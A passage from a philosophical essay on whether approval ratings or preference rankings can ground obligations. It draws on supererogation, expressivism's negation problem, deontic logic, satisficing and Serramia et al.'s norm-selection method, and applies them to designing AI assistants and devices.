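The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that neither side has a decisive argument. Urmson came to regret the word "supererogation" in 1988 because it groups heroic sacrifice with small acts of decency, but he never took back the claim that heroic acts are not obligatory.

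Even if the sceptics were right, most of their arguments wouldn't show that approving of an act obliges us to do it. The good-ought tie-up applies to the best action available, which has to be identified by comparing the alternatives, and an approval rating doesn't include that comparison. Pybus denies that praising the soldier commits us to doing what he did. If everyone threw themselves on the grenade, nobody would be saved, and if every doctor went to the plague city, the rest of the world would have none. She thinks our praise commits us to being as brave as we can in our own lives. An agoraphobe who does an elderly neighbour's shopping may show as much courage as the soldier.

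Hale's view is stronger, because it does make each morally good act a duty, at least when no other duty competes with it. But a user who rates sharing her playlists at 0.9 has said that she is in favour of it, not that it is morally good. So even if Hale is right, the rating doesn't show that sharing them is a duty.

### Would very strong approval be enough?

A programmer might accept all this for ordinary approval and still hope that approval turns into obligation once it is strong enough. That would work if people approved more strongly of obligatory acts than of optional ones. They don't seem to:

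| | People admire it greatly | People hardly notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | a doctor stays with his patients during a plague | a borrower returns a car by noon |
| Optional | a doctor volunteers to work in a plague-ridden city | someone does a neighbour a small favour |

Suppose people rate the volunteer at 0.95 and the punctual borrower at 0.3. A cut-off of 0.3 or lower makes returning the car obligatory, but it also obliges doctors to volunteer for the plague city. A cut-off between the two ratings is worse, because it still obliges doctors to volunteer but lets the borrower keep the car.

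The borrower's score depends on what the scale measures. If it measures credit, the score is low, because people earn little or no credit for merely doing their duty. If it measures how acceptable an act is, as the smart speaker survey did, the borrower should get top marks, because everybody fully approves of returning a borrowed car on time. But volunteering and the small favour should get top marks too, so all four acts in the table would have about the same score. On either reading, no cut-off separates the top row from the bottom row.

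Moral value doesn't separate duties from acts that go beyond duty either. As Archer points out, saving a life is sometimes a duty, while a small favour can go beyond duty although it does far less good. An act is supererogatory when it is better than the least the person could permissibly have done in that situation, and that minimum varies between situations.

An action can be less admirable in circumstances where it is obligatory. Suppose the soldier could have saved his squad by kicking the grenade into a pit, at no risk to himself. It seems plausible, as Archer says of rescues without risk, that he would have had to do it. We would admire him less for saving the same number of people, and blame him more if he didn't. The danger in the actual case makes his deed both more admirable and optional.

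An act can become obligatory without getting any better. Driving a friend to the airport in the middle of the night is a generous favour. Once the driver has promised to do it, she is obliged to, but the promise makes the drive neither longer nor more useful. If people's approval changes at all, it may well go down, because she is now only keeping her word.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a difference between goodness and duty that helps explain these cases. Goodness is open-ended, since however much someone gives to charity, she could give more. Duties are comparatively well defined, and it is usually clear whether a person has fulfilled them. The borrower fulfils his by returning the car by noon, and giving the return a higher score wouldn't make him any more obliged to do it.

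### One place too few for "not"

The arguments so far have assumed that judging an act to be obligatory involves more than being in favour of it, which expressivists may seem unable to accept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* defines their view as the claim that moral statements express mental states other than beliefs, such as attitudes, and get their meaning from those states. On a simple version, someone who says that stealing is wrong expresses disapproval of stealing. If moral judgements are only attitudes, one might expect that being strongly enough in favour of an act is all it takes to judge it obligatory.

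Expressivists have had trouble with this idea because of the word "not". Nicholas Unwin pointed out the problem around 2000, and Schroeder (2008) explains it in detail in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*. The sentence "Jon thinks that stealing is wrong" has three places for a "not", but "Jon disapproves of stealing" has only two.

| What Jon thinks | Status of stealing, according to Jon | In terms of disapproval |
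|---|---|---|
| Jon thinks that stealing is wrong | prohibited | Jon disapproves of stealing |
| Jon does *not* think that stealing is wrong | open: he may have no view | Jon does *not* disapprove of stealing |
| Jon thinks that stealing is *not* wrong | permitted | ? |
| Jon thinks that *not* stealing is wrong | obligatory | Jon disapproves of *not* stealing |

The gap is in the row for "permitted". Jon's lack of disapproval of stealing can't fill it, because he may never have thought about stealing. Disapproval of not stealing can't fill it either, because then Jon would think people *must* steal. If disapproval is the only attitude, we can't distinguish thinking that an act is permitted from having no view about it.

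Schroeder shows that thinking stealing is not wrong can't be a matter of disapproving of something else, x. The thought that stealing is not wrong has to clash with the thought that it is wrong. He thinks expressivists can explain such a clash only if a person has the same attitude towards two things that can't both happen, like someone who intends to go out tonight and also intends to stay in. So x would have to be incompatible with stealing. By the same reasoning, thinking that *not* stealing is not wrong would mean disapproving of some y that is incompatible with not stealing. But then x could happen only if one didn't steal, and y only if one did, so x and y would be incompatible too, and the thoughts that stealing is not wrong and that not stealing is not wrong would clash. They shouldn't, since together they amount to the thought that stealing is optional, and people can coherently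 think an action is optional, as they normally do about buying a friend dinner.

The natural repair is to add a second attitude, tolerance, for what one considers permitted. Simon Blackburn first used only "booing" and "hooraying", which correspond to "prohibited" and "obligatory" and so leave no attitude for "permitted". He later combined hooraying with tolerance. Schroeder agrees that a second attitude supplies what was missing, but he objects that adding it doesn't explain why nobody can consistently disapprove of stealing and tolerate it. Disapproval and tolerance are two different attitudes towards the same thing, and expressivists simply declare them incompatible.

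Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons go further and introduce a new kind of attitude for each more complex moral sentence built with "not", "and" or "or". They define each attitude by what it is inconsistent with. Schroeder objects that this gives expressivists endlessly many things to explain without explaining any of them. Horgan and Timmons have also proposed a solution that attaches the "not" to the predicate. Mabrito (2018) argues that this solution is incomplete in *Does Contrary-Forming Predicate Negation Solve the Negation Problem?*.

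Allan Gibbard imagines planners who have decided, for every act, either to do it or not to do it, and are never neutral between the two. A planner who thinks an act is not wrong must therefore also think that omitting it is wrong. This makes every permitted act obligatory in Gibbard's model, which is the same mistake as designing a device to treat its user's approval as an order.

James Dreier corrects this by letting the planners be indifferent. In his sense, a planner is indifferent if she has decided that it doesn't matter which option she takes, and undecided if she hasn't made up her mind. An act is then permitted but not obligatory if it ties with another option for first place. Schroeder calls this the best of the existing solutions, although he thinks it still takes for granted that disapproval and tolerance clash. Dreier worries that expressivists may have to explain the difference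 between indifference and indecision before they can use it.

Anyone who collects ratings needs to make a similar distinction, because a 0 can mean that a user is neutral or, as in the consensus method of Serramia and colleagues, that the user's view is unknown. One user may have considered whether her assistant should share her playlists and not care either way, while another has never thought about it. A device that stores a 0 for both will treat them alike, even though only the first has given an answer.

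Schroeder's own solution is to split disapproval into two parts. To disapprove of stealing, he suggests, is to be *for blaming* people for stealing, where "being for" something is a very general positive attitude. This creates the missing place for a "not":

- Jon thinks that stealing is wrong if he is for blaming for stealing.
- Jon lacks that view if he is *not* for blaming for stealing.
- Jon thinks that stealing is permitted if he is for *not* blaming for stealing.
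- Jon thinks that stealing is obligatory if he is for blaming for *not* stealing.

The first and third thoughts clash because both involve the same attitude, being for, but one is being for blaming and the other is being for not blaming, and nobody can do both. Schroeder uses blame only as an example, and says that being for avoiding an act would work as well. He insists that any successful solution must have this two-part structure.

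Schwartz and Hom, in *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem*, accept that expressivists need more structure, but they would add a quantifier (a word like "all" or "some") instead of inserting an activity such as blaming between the attitude and the act, as Schroeder does. Some expressivists deny that the clash needs a substantive explanation. Schroeder admits that he has solved the problem only for a language of purely normative sentences, and that he hasn't shown that the solution works when those are mixed with ordinary descriptions.

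The dispute is mainly about how to represent the thought that an act is permitted. The thought that it is obligatory is easier to represent, because expressivists can describe it as disapproving of not doing the act, or as being for blaming people for not doing it. Both are attitudes towards the omission, so stronger approval of the act itself amounts to neither. Blackburn's hooraying is an exception because it is an attitude towards the act, but he uses it specifically for acts that one considers obligatory. A user who tells a survey that sharing her playlists is completely acceptable is tolerating it, not hooraying it in that sense.

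## Would a complete ranking of the options be enough?

An approval rating covers only one action, not its alternatives. Suppose a system has a complete ranking, from best to worst, of everything the borrower of the car could do. Deontic logicians have defined obligation in terms of such rankings for more than fifty years, so one might expect this one to settle the question that the dinner's rating left open.

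### What happens in all the best options

The Swedish logician Bengt Hansson published the standard definition in 1969: an action is obligatory if it happens in all the best options. Logicians already called an action obligatory if it happens in every acceptable option. Hansson's definition adds that an option is acceptable only if it is one of the best. Parent (2021), in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*, also credits Sven Danielsson, who had worked on the idea a year earlier. David Lewis gave his own version in 1973, and Spohn (1975), in *An Analysis of Hansson's Dyadic Deontic Logic*, gave a complete set of axioms and defended the definition against two objections.

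The ranking is most useful when something has already gone wrong. Lewis (2000), in *Papers in ethics and social philosophy*, gives the example of a robbery. There ought to be no robbery, and so there ought not to be a robbery followed by help for the victim. But given that there has been a robbery, the victim ought to get help. If we only divide the options into good and bad, we can't explain this, because every option with a robbery is bad. With a ranking, we can set aside the options without a robbery, which are no longer available, and look for the best remaining options. The victim gets help in all of these best options. Logicians write this obligation as O(help/robbery), which means "help is obligatory, given the robbery".

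When a ranking is incomplete, the meaning of "best" matters. Suppose the man with the kitchen speaker can't compare jazz with Bach, so neither is better and they aren't equally good. Parent distinguishes two meanings of "best". An option is maximal if no other option is better, and optimal if it is at least as good as every other option. Jazz and Bach are both maximal, but neither is optimal. If "best" means optimal, there are no best options, so any action trivially "happens in all the best options", even breaking the speaker.

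*Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I* (Goble, 2003) uses a rule that works even when no option is best. An action is obligatory if it happens in some option and in every option at least as good as that one. If jazz and Bach are incomparable, this rule obliges the speaker to play each of them. Some logicians welcome this result because they want to represent conflicting obligations.

A complete ranking avoids both problems. The two meanings of "best" coincide, as Parent proves, and Goble's rule no longer produces conflicts.

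### Three places to draw the line

The borrower has these options:

- A: he returns the car by noon and buys his friend dinner;
- B: he returns the car by noon and goes home;
- C: he keeps the car until the evening.

A is better than B, and B is better than C. The borrower buys dinner in A, the only best option, so under the standard definition he is obligated to buy dinner. Almost everyone would accept the ranking but not this conclusion.

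The conclusion depends on a bridge principle, a rule for deriving what is permitted or obligatory from what is better or worse. Under the standard definition, only the best is permitted. A much weaker principle is that any option at least as good as a permitted one is also permitted. If we adopt this weaker principle and assume that the borrower has at least one permitted option, three sets of permitted options fit the ranking.

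| Permitted options | Returning the car by noon | Buying dinner |
|---|---|---|
| A | obligatory | obligatory |
| A and B | obligatory | optional |
| A, B and C | optional | optional |

No other set of permitted options works. The borrower can't be permitted to choose A or C but not B, for example, because B is better than C. Option A as a whole is obligatory only in the first row, and most people's view of borrowed cars matches the second. The third row would suit a friend who would rather have the car by noon but doesn't need it that day and doesn't mind when it comes back.

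With n options and no ties, there are n places to draw the line between permitted and forbidden options, and only one of them makes the top option obligatory. If some options are tied, the line can't separate them, so there is one place for each level of the ranking. A longer or more detailed ranking has more places for the line.

Even with a score for each option, a system can't always separate permissible options from impermissible ones by drawing a line at the biggest gap in the scores. This rule seems to work if A is worth 10 points, B 9 and C 0, since it permits A and B but not C. But it fails for the soldier who can save his squad by throwing himself on a grenade. The biggest gap there is between sacrificing himself and not doing so, which means the rule would make his sacrifice a duty.

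Standard deontic logic gives no reason to choose one row of the table over another either, because its laws, such as the rule that nothing is both obligatory and prohibited, hold in all three. Goble proves that the logic has exactly the same theorems if every ranking has only two levels, one for ideal options and one for the rest.

Lewis comes close to including this choice in his own system. One of his models uses nested sets of options. Each set is a permissible way to separate the ideal options from the rest, and some are stricter than others. For the borrower, these are the three sets in the table. Lewis counts an action as obligatory if it happens throughout at least one set. The set that contains only A is enough to make dinner obligatory, so the strictest set always determines what is obligatory. If he had required the action to happen throughout every set, the borrower wouldn't even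 have a duty to return the car.

### Whose ranking is it?

The standard definition looks better if the ranking comes from a lawgiver. In *Deontic Logic and Preference Change*, van Benthem and Liu suggest reading the ranking as the preferences of a lawgiver or moral authority, which match the agent's own only in the "happy Kantian case", where people want to do what they ought to do. A lawgiver might rank the borrower's options only by whether they comply with the law. Dinner would then make no difference, A and B would tie for first place, and the definition would give the right answer, but the ranking would already take into account what the borrower has to do.

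*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) gives the example of Cattown, where most people like cats and dislike dogs. The mayor, Mary, forbids dogs and lets people choose whether to have a cat. In the model, an obligation is a strict preference, and a liberty (the status of an optional action) is indifference. Because Mary did not make cats compulsory, the model treats Cattown as indifferent between having cats and not having them, even though most residents like cats. If she had made them compulsory, the model would show a strict preference for cats, though the residents' tastes would be the same.

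Deriving a ranking from norms in this way is fairly harmless. But a device that starts with a user's preferences has to derive norms from them, and nobody has decided which of those preferences are rules.

Van Benthem and Liu also show how a command or a suggestion changes a ranking. A suggestion removes any preference for options without the suggested action over options with it, and breaks ties in favor of the action. Suppose the man in the kitchen likes jazz and Bach equally, and a friend suggests Bach. Bach is now his only best option, so it is obligatory by the standard definition, even though his friend only suggested it.

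### Sven Ove Hansson's alternative

Another Swedish philosopher, Sven Ove Hansson, thinks that logicians should give up the standard definition. His main complaint, in *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics* (2002), is that if an action is obligatory, the definition makes everything it logically involves obligatory too. Suppose someone has to take a boat without the owner's consent and use it to rescue a drowning person. The definition implies that he has to take the boat without consent, as if that were a duty in its own right. It also implies that if someone ought to mail a letter, she ought to mail it or burn it.

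(The argument that the speaker's duty to play Bach would make jazz prohibited relied on the same assumption. Without it, the speaker still couldn't play both, so the conflict between the two duties remains.)

Hansson compares actions directly instead of looking for the best options. He argues from two examples that q need not be obligatory just because p is obligatory and q is at least as good as p. Returning a borrowed car washed and with a full tank is better than just returning it, but only returning it is obligatory. And if someone ought to visit his sick aunt, visiting her and entering her flat left foot first is just as good, but he doesn't have to enter that way.

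His own proposal compares the omissions. He calls it contranegativity:

> If p is obligatory, and not-p is at least as good as not-q, then q is obligatory.

In symbols, O(p) and (not-p) ≥ (not-q) together yield O(q). Suppose p is working hard and q is staying sober. If you ought to work hard, and being drunk is worse than not working hard, then you also ought to stay sober.

The washed car is not a counterexample to this principle. A borrower who returns the car dirty has failed to return it washed and with a full tank, but that isn't nearly as bad as failing to return it. So his duty to return the car doesn't create a duty to wash it.

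Hansson shows that contranegativity is equivalent to the weaker bridge principle, applied to actions, that whatever is at least as good as something permitted is also permitted. To derive contranegativity from this principle, suppose p is obligatory and not-p is at least as good as not-q. If q were not obligatory, not-q would be permitted. Not-p would then be permitted too, since it is at least as good. But this contradicts the assumption that p is obligatory, so q must be obligatory.

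Contranegativity only derives further duties from existing ones, so it holds trivially if nothing is obligatory.

Hansson's appendix assumes finitely many actions (counting logically equivalent ones as the same) and a complete ranking that is transitive, so that if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is at least as good as z. Then, if something is obligatory, contranegativity is equivalent to there being a limit f such that p is obligatory exactly when not-p is no better than f. So an action is obligatory if omitting it is bad enough, but the ranking doesn't determine f, which sets how bad the omission must be.

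For instance, it is bad to leave a borrowed car unwashed, worse to leave the tank empty, and worse still not to return the car by noon. If we set f at the last of these, the borrower only has to return the car. If we set it at the empty tank, he also has to fill the tank, and if we set it at the unwashed car, he has to wash the car as well. All three limits satisfy contranegativity. Hansson counts it as an advantage that one ranking can support several words of different strength. He considers "must" stricter than "ought", and "ought" stricter than "should", so a borrower could say that he must return the car, ought to fill the tank and should wash the car.

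Some limits produce contradictory duties. Hansson shows that every complete ranking in which an action and its omission can be compared has some limit that makes both obligatory. For music and silence, we can set the limit f at whichever is better. Neither is then better than f, so the speaker must avoid both. Contranegativity permits this strict limit, so we have to choose a more lenient one to avoid the contradiction.

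### From whole options to single actions

A ranking of whole options, such as A, B and C, also doesn't tell us how to rank the omissions that Hansson's principle compares. "Not buying dinner" is part of several options, some good and some bad. Suppose we add a fourth option, in which the borrower keeps the car but buys dinner, and give each option a value:

| | Buys dinner | Doesn't buy dinner |
|---|---|---|
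| Returns the car by noon | 10 | 8 |
| Keeps the car until the evening | 2 | 0 |

The same ranking of the four options can produce different duties, depending on how we compare omissions. If we compare them by their worst cases, not returning the car and not buying dinner are equally bad, because each can lead to 0. By contranegativity, the duty to return the car then implies a duty to buy dinner. If we also count the best cases, not buying dinner (at best 8) is less bad than not returning the car (at best 2), and the duty to buy dinner no longer follows.

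Hansson considers several such methods. He finds the worst-case method extreme, because it makes a worthless piece of paper as good as a ticket in a two-ticket lottery for a million. One of his alternatives gives the best case a weight δ between 0 and 1 and the worst case the rest:

value of an action = δ × best case + (1 − δ) × worst case

When δ is one half, not returning the car gets 1 and not buying dinner gets 4, but the limit f still has to be set. This method avoids the boat and letter problems, but Hansson finds the resulting logic too complicated, and he leaves open which kind of preference is the best basis for obligations.

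His system doesn't solve the problem of deriving obligations from a ranking, and he doesn't claim it does. It is more useful for finding further duties once some are known. For example, given a rule against sharing a user's address, an AI system could infer that it must not share anything worse.

### Obligatory if better than not doing it

Osherson and Weinstein (2014), in *Deontic modality based on preference*, define obligation more directly: an action is obligatory if doing it is better than not doing it. To compare the two, one imagines a situation where the action happens and one where it doesn't, each as close as possible to the actual situation, and judges which is better. An action is permitted if doing it is no worse than not doing it.

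They start with conditional obligation. Given p, q is obligatory if p with q is better than p without q. For example, suppose someone saves a drowning person and then gives an interview. Saving the person and being modest is better than saving the person and bragging, so modesty is obligatory given the rescue. They reject another definition, on which p commits you to q if not doing p is better than doing p without q, because it is better to save someone and brag than to let them drown.

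Their definition makes an action obligatory whenever doing it is better than not doing it. In the car example, buying dinner is better than not buying it, so it is obligatory. An action can be optional only if doing it and omitting it are exactly equally good. That excludes all supererogatory acts, as well as small lapses that are bad but not prohibited.

Osherson and Weinstein's system includes a principle close to Hansson's, and they find it plausible. But they think the positive version is "equally reasonable": if q is obligatory and p is better than q, then p is obligatory too. Hansson rejected the positive version because of the washed car example, and he seems right if "obligatory" has its ordinary meaning.

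Their "obligatory" is closer in meaning to "it would be good if", a phrase they use when they discuss what it would mean for an obligation to be obligatory. They don't claim to have found the one correct deontic logic, and they say that different purposes may require different systems.

The system makes sense as a logic of recommendations. It lets us recommend that someone spend Saturday morning at the office, where people are waiting for her work, and also that she spend it with her children. Each would be better than not doing it, though she can't do both. Treating such recommendations as orders would bring back the conflict between jazz and Bach.

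### Maximising, satisficing and no line at all

In ethics, the question of where to draw the line matters most to consequentialists, who judge actions by how good their outcomes are. They have given at least three answers.

Maximisers draw the line directly below the best option, as the standard definition does. In 1903, G. E. Moore defined a duty as the action that will cause more good than any possible alternative. The main argument for this view is that once a comparison takes every drawback into account, nothing seems left to justify choosing the worse option.

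The usual reply to the maximising view is that it demands too much. Someone who has just given money to famine relief could nearly always do more good by giving again, and the view implies that she does wrong whenever she stops too early. This reply won't persuade a maximiser who accepts that morality is very demanding. But the argument for maximising has the same gap as the good-ought tie-up, since it doesn't show that choosing the worse option violates an obligation.

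Satisficers think that an option only has to be good enough. Michael Slote brought this idea into ethics in 1984, borrowing the word "satisficing" from the economist Herbert Simon. He argued that people often settle for what is good enough without being foolish or wrong. In one of his examples, a hotel manager finds a poor family whose car has broken down late in the evening and gives them a free cabin. The manager picks the first suitable cabin on his list without searching for the best one, and he seems to have treated the family well.

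Ben Bradley objected in 2006 that satisficing permits people to prevent good outcomes for no reason. Suppose the manager has two vacant cabins and could give the family the nicer one without any sacrifice by anyone. If the other cabin is good enough, satisficing permits him to deliberately give them that one, which seems mean. A satisficer could answer that people may choose less than the best only when choosing the best would require some sacrifice from them. That is more plausible, but then which options are permissible depends on the sacrifice required of the person acting as well as on how good the options are, so a ranking by goodness alone wouldn't be enough to identify them.

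Alastair Norcross, who defends scalar consequentialism, denies that any line is correct. On his view, there are only better and worse actions, and more or less reason to do them. His main argument is that any line would be arbitrary. If people had a duty to give 10% of their income to charity, giving 9% would be wrong but giving 10% would not. Yet increasing a donation from 9% to 10% does about as much additional good as increasing it from 10% to 11%, which would not affect whether the person had done wrong.

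One reply is that a ranking leaves open questions that people need answered. The borrower wants to know whether he may keep the car until the evening, and "that would be somewhat worse" doesn't answer that. An exact line can also serve a purpose even if its location is arbitrary, as with speed limits. Norcross can accept that people have good practical reasons to set such limits, for instance to decide whom to blame, but he denies that the limits reflect a moral fact that existed before anyone set them.

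Norcross's view doesn't help with deriving obligations from a ranking, because it ranks the options without making any of them obligatory. A requirement to maximise does help, but it is an extra ethical premise, and it is much less plausible for music than for famine relief. Even someone who thinks morality requires maximising wouldn't think that a speaker does wrong by playing its owner's second-favourite album.

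The disagreement also bears on the logic. According to Heikki-Pekka Innala, Bas van Fraassen wanted deontic logic to be neutral, avoiding any thesis that rules out a tenable position in ethics. The principle that only the best is permitted isn't neutral, since it rules out satisficing. The principle that whatever is at least as good as something permitted is also permitted is more neutral, because maximisers and satisficers can both accept it. But if we rank options by their outcomes, people who think it is wrong to kill one person to save five will reject it.

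### An agent that always picks the top option

An engineer might reply that a device doesn't need obligations. If it always picks the best available option, it will return the car anyway, because that happens in option A. It will also buy dinner, which nobody will object to.

Boutilier, in *A Modal Characterization of Defeasible Deontic Conditionals and Conditional Goals*, develops something like this for planning systems. He treats an agent's goals as obligations, which can be just the goals its designer gave it. The agent has a ranking of situations and tries to bring about the best ones consistent with what it believes. For instance, its goal is to have its umbrella if it is raining and to leave the umbrella at home otherwise. Such an agent is better off than one with a single fixed goal, which has no guidance when it can't achieve that goal.

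Even for Boutilier, "pick the best option" isn't a complete instruction, because an agent that doesn't know whether it will rain can't tell which choice leads to the best situation. It also needs a strategy for choosing under uncertainty, and he describes several.

The engineer is right about the easy cases. As long as sending Ruth's and Maria's health summaries has no downside, two trackers that always pick the top option will send both every evening. Ruth could do without hers, while Maria counts a missing one as a failure, but this difference doesn't affect what the trackers do.

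A difference appears one evening when both trackers are low on battery and won't be able to record the night's sleep if they send the summary. Ruth's tracker may as well skip the summary, while Maria's should send it and do without the recording. A ranking that puts sending above not sending on a normal evening doesn't specify how much a tracker should give up to send the summary.

The engineer can answer that a complete ranking would include the evenings with a low battery. Maria would rank "summary but no sleep recording" first, Ruth would rank it second, and both trackers would do the right thing. This is a good answer, and the women could state those preferences without mentioning an obligation. But covering every drawback that might come up takes a great many comparisons. Filling in the ones they haven't made requires knowing how Maria and Ruth view a missing summary, which can't be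 learned from their preferences on normal evenings.

Competing goals raise a similar problem. One of Boutilier's example goals is to pick up a shipment from a wholesaler by 9 a.m. Suppose a delivery robot could also do several small errands on the way that its owner would like done. If the robot adds up the value of everything it gets done, enough errands will outweigh picking up the shipment on time. That is fine if the owner merely likes having the shipment early, but if she has promised it to a customer, the robot shouldn't be late, however many errands it could do. A ranking can always put the shipment first, but only if the designer knows that it deserves this priority.

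The difference is clearest after the action has been omitted. In 1963, Roderick Chisholm described a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them that he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. Parent shows how a ranking can represent this:

| Level | What the man does |
|---|---|
| Best | goes and tells them |
| Middle | goes without telling them, or stays at home and doesn't tell them |
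| Worst | stays at home but tells them he is coming |

He goes in the best option, so going is obligatory. If he stays at home, the best remaining option is not to tell them. A ranking can therefore include duties that arise only after a violation. An agent that follows the ranking will then do the right thing next, which Boutilier calls making the best of a bad situation.

But an agent that looks only at the best remaining options loses track of the violation. Once the man has stayed at home, he stays at home in every remaining option, including the best one, so by the standard definition staying at home is obligatory, given that he stays at home. The same is true of anything that has already happened. To know that the man has let his neighbours down, the agent has to remember that going was obligatory. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, distinguish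 such "contextual" obligations from conditional obligations as people ordinarily understand them, and extend the systems of Bengt Hansson and Lewis to clarify the difference.

In Cattown, a household that keeps a dog despite the ban must put up a fence, and the fence must be white. Having a dog and a fence is better than having a dog and no fence, but the dog is still illegal. Commercial contracts work similarly. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* lists duties that a contract may impose on a party who delivers late or not at all, such as informing the other party, compensating them for damage, replacing defective goods and paying penalties.

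A ranking can put such repairs above doing nothing, whether or not anyone owes them. Suppose a shop usually adds a free sample to its parcels and forgets one. Sending the sample later would be better than not sending it, just as paying compensation for a late delivery is better than not paying. The ranking is the same in both cases, but only the customer whose delivery was late is owed anything.

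If a tracker's battery dies before it can send its summary, both women would probably rather their daughters got an explanation than heard nothing. Ruth's tracker can include the explanation in the next evening's summary. Maria's should send the explanation as soon as it has power again, because her daughter is waiting to hear that she is all right.

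## What does it add to know how people judge not doing the action?

A ranking of the borrower's options shows that going home is worse than buying his friend dinner, but not whether going home is bad. The most direct way to find out is to ask people to judge the omission separately, as good, bad or neither.

### Nine combinations

Roderick Chisholm took this approach in his 1963 article *Supererogation and Offence*. Doing an action can be good, neutral or bad, and so can omitting it, which makes nine combinations. The names in the table are Chisholm's, as Juruś reports them in *Pojęcia wartościujące i deontyczne u A. Meinonga i R. Chisholma* (1994).

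| | Bad to omit | Neutral to omit | Good to omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good to do | *obligatory*: holding a guard post under attack | *supererogatory*: lending a friend a book | giving a spare ticket to one friend, when the only alternative is giving it to another |
| Neutral to do | *neutral*: returning a colleague's greeting | *indifferent*: carrying a pen | *neutral*: keeping a book that a friend would like to borrow |
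| Bad to do | returning a car at noon, after promising one person to do so and another person not to | *offence*: emptying a rude diner's plate over him | *forbidden*: embezzling an employer's money |

The borrower's dinner belongs in the same cell as the book, which is Chisholm's own example.

The two unnamed corners are doubtful. Mellema (1987), in *Quasi-Supererogation*, leaves them out because he doubts that people can perform such acts. McNamara, in *Praise, Blame, Obligation, and DWE*, excludes them by counting only judgements that take everything into account. If someone deserves praise, all in all, for saving a drowning child, she can't also deserve praise for not saving the child. One could similarly say that not giving the spare ticket to one friend is good because the other friend gets it. Without these corners, seven combinations remain.

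### Is it always bad to omit something good?

Asking how people judge the omission would be pointless if the answer followed from their judgement of the act. The Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong, whose classification of acts was Chisholm's starting point, thought it did. In his example, a doctor who goes to a patient who has called for him does no more than he must, but everyone will condemn him if he enjoys himself elsewhere instead. Meinong thought that omitting a meritorious act was bad too, though he was reluctant to use so strong a word and called the omission merely "allowable".

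According to Juruś, this comes from how Meinong defined goodness. A state of affairs is good if it is fitting to be glad when it exists and sorry when it doesn't, so the absence of something good is bad, and the absence of something bad is good.

Chisholm objected that Meinong's definition implies that there is far too much good and evil in the world. No one is ten feet tall, so there are no ten-foot people who suffer, make mistakes or behave wickedly, and by the definition each of these absences is good. The absence of happy or virtuous ten-foot people is bad by the same definition. The same goes for people eleven feet tall, twelve feet tall and so on. Chisholm thought that a suffering giant would be bad, but that the absence of one is neither good nor bad.

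How people judge an act doesn't seem to settle how they judge its omission. Urmson's soldier deserves praise for throwing himself on a grenade, but he would have deserved no blame for not doing so. McNamara suggests that someone who rushes past a colleague without returning a greeting may deserve a little blame, although returning it would have earned no credit.

### Scores for performing and for skipping

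In 2023, Marc Serramia and his collaborators were dropping obligations from their work on smart speakers, but he and a different group kept them in their work on choosing norms for whole societies. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) describes each moral value, such as civility, by two functions. One scores performing each action and the other scores not performing it, both on a scale from −1 (blameworthy) to 1 (praiseworthy).

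The only restriction on the performing and skipping scores is that their product can't be positive. They therefore can't both be positive or both be negative, which excludes the same two corners as before. The skipping score doesn't have to be the exact opposite of the performing score.

Serramia and colleagues take from the ethics literature a principle about when a norm promotes a value:

- an obligation does so if the action is good to perform and bad to skip;
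- a permission does so if the action is good to perform;
- a prohibition does so if the action is good to skip and bad to perform.

They then propose formulas for how much a norm promotes a value. Let p be the score for performing the action and s the score for skipping it.

| Norm | How much it promotes the value |
|---|---|
| Obligation | (p − s) / 2 |
| Permission | k × (p − s) / 2 |
| Prohibition | (s − p) / 2 |

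Whoever chooses the norms sets k, a number between 0 and 1. At 0, permissions have no weight, and at 1 they have as much weight as obligations. A negative result means that the norm works against the value.

The running example is a game in which agents walk from one place to another and find litter in their way. They can kick it aside or carry it to a bin. Two values matter, civility and timeliness. Civility ranks higher, so it gets a weight of 2 and timeliness gets a weight of 1.

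| Action | Civility: perform / skip | Timeliness: perform / skip |
|---|---|---|
| Clean up litter in one's way | 0.8 / 0 | −0.5 / 0.5 |
| Clean up all litter in sight | 1 / 0 | −1 / 1 |
| Kick litter aside | −1 / 1 | 1 / −1 |

The program has three norms to choose from: an obligation to clean up litter in one's way, an obligation to clean up all litter in sight, and a permission to kick litter aside. For the obligation to clean up litter in one's way, the calculation is:

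- civility: (0.8 − 0) / 2 = 0.4
- timeliness: (−0.5 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.5
- total: 2 × 0.4 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0.3

The obligation to clean up everything gets 0, and the permission to kick gets −1 when k is 1. The program selects the obligation to clean up litter in one's way. It can select only one of the three, because the permission is incompatible with both obligations and the broader obligation makes the narrower one redundant.

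But by the principle that Serramia and colleagues started from, this obligation to clean up promotes neither civility nor timeliness. Cleaning up is praiseworthy for civility, like lending a book, but skipping it is neutral because the litter doesn't belong to the agent. For timeliness, skipping it is good. Their formal conditions leave out this principle, since they require that obliging an action never work against a value for which the action is praiseworthy, whatever the score for skipping it.

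### Why a permission cannot win

The result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. A permission always scores k times as much as an obligation to do the same thing. If the obligation's total is positive, it scores higher than the permission, or equally high when k is 1. If the total is negative, the program does best to select neither. So a permission to clean up never beats an obligation to clean up, however acceptable it is to leave the litter where it is. (There is an exception if the obligation clashes with some other norm and the permission doesn't.)

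Serramia and colleagues note part of this themselves when they discuss an example with k at 0.5, where obliging a praiseworthy action always promotes the value more than permitting it, regardless of how blameworthy it is to skip. They don't treat this as a problem, but it defeats the purpose of scoring the omission. The two women whose health trackers send their daughters a summary both give sending it 0.9. If Ruth gives a missing summary 0 and Maria gives it −0.9, the obligation scores 0.45 for Ruth and 0.9 for Maria. The program now has the information that distinguishes the two women, but it still obliges both trackers to send the summary.

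One can defend the method as a tool for lawmakers, and Serramia and colleagues have policy makers in mind. A town council might decide that people must now pick up litter, even if leaving it was acceptable before, and the score measures how well such a rule would serve civility. On this reading, though, the obligation comes from the council's decision, and the scores are only reasons for making it.

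The method would also be easy to correct by having the program consider an obligation only if skipping the action has a negative score on balance. For the litter in one's way, skipping scores 2 × 0 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the program would not consider the obligation.

### Where the obligations come from

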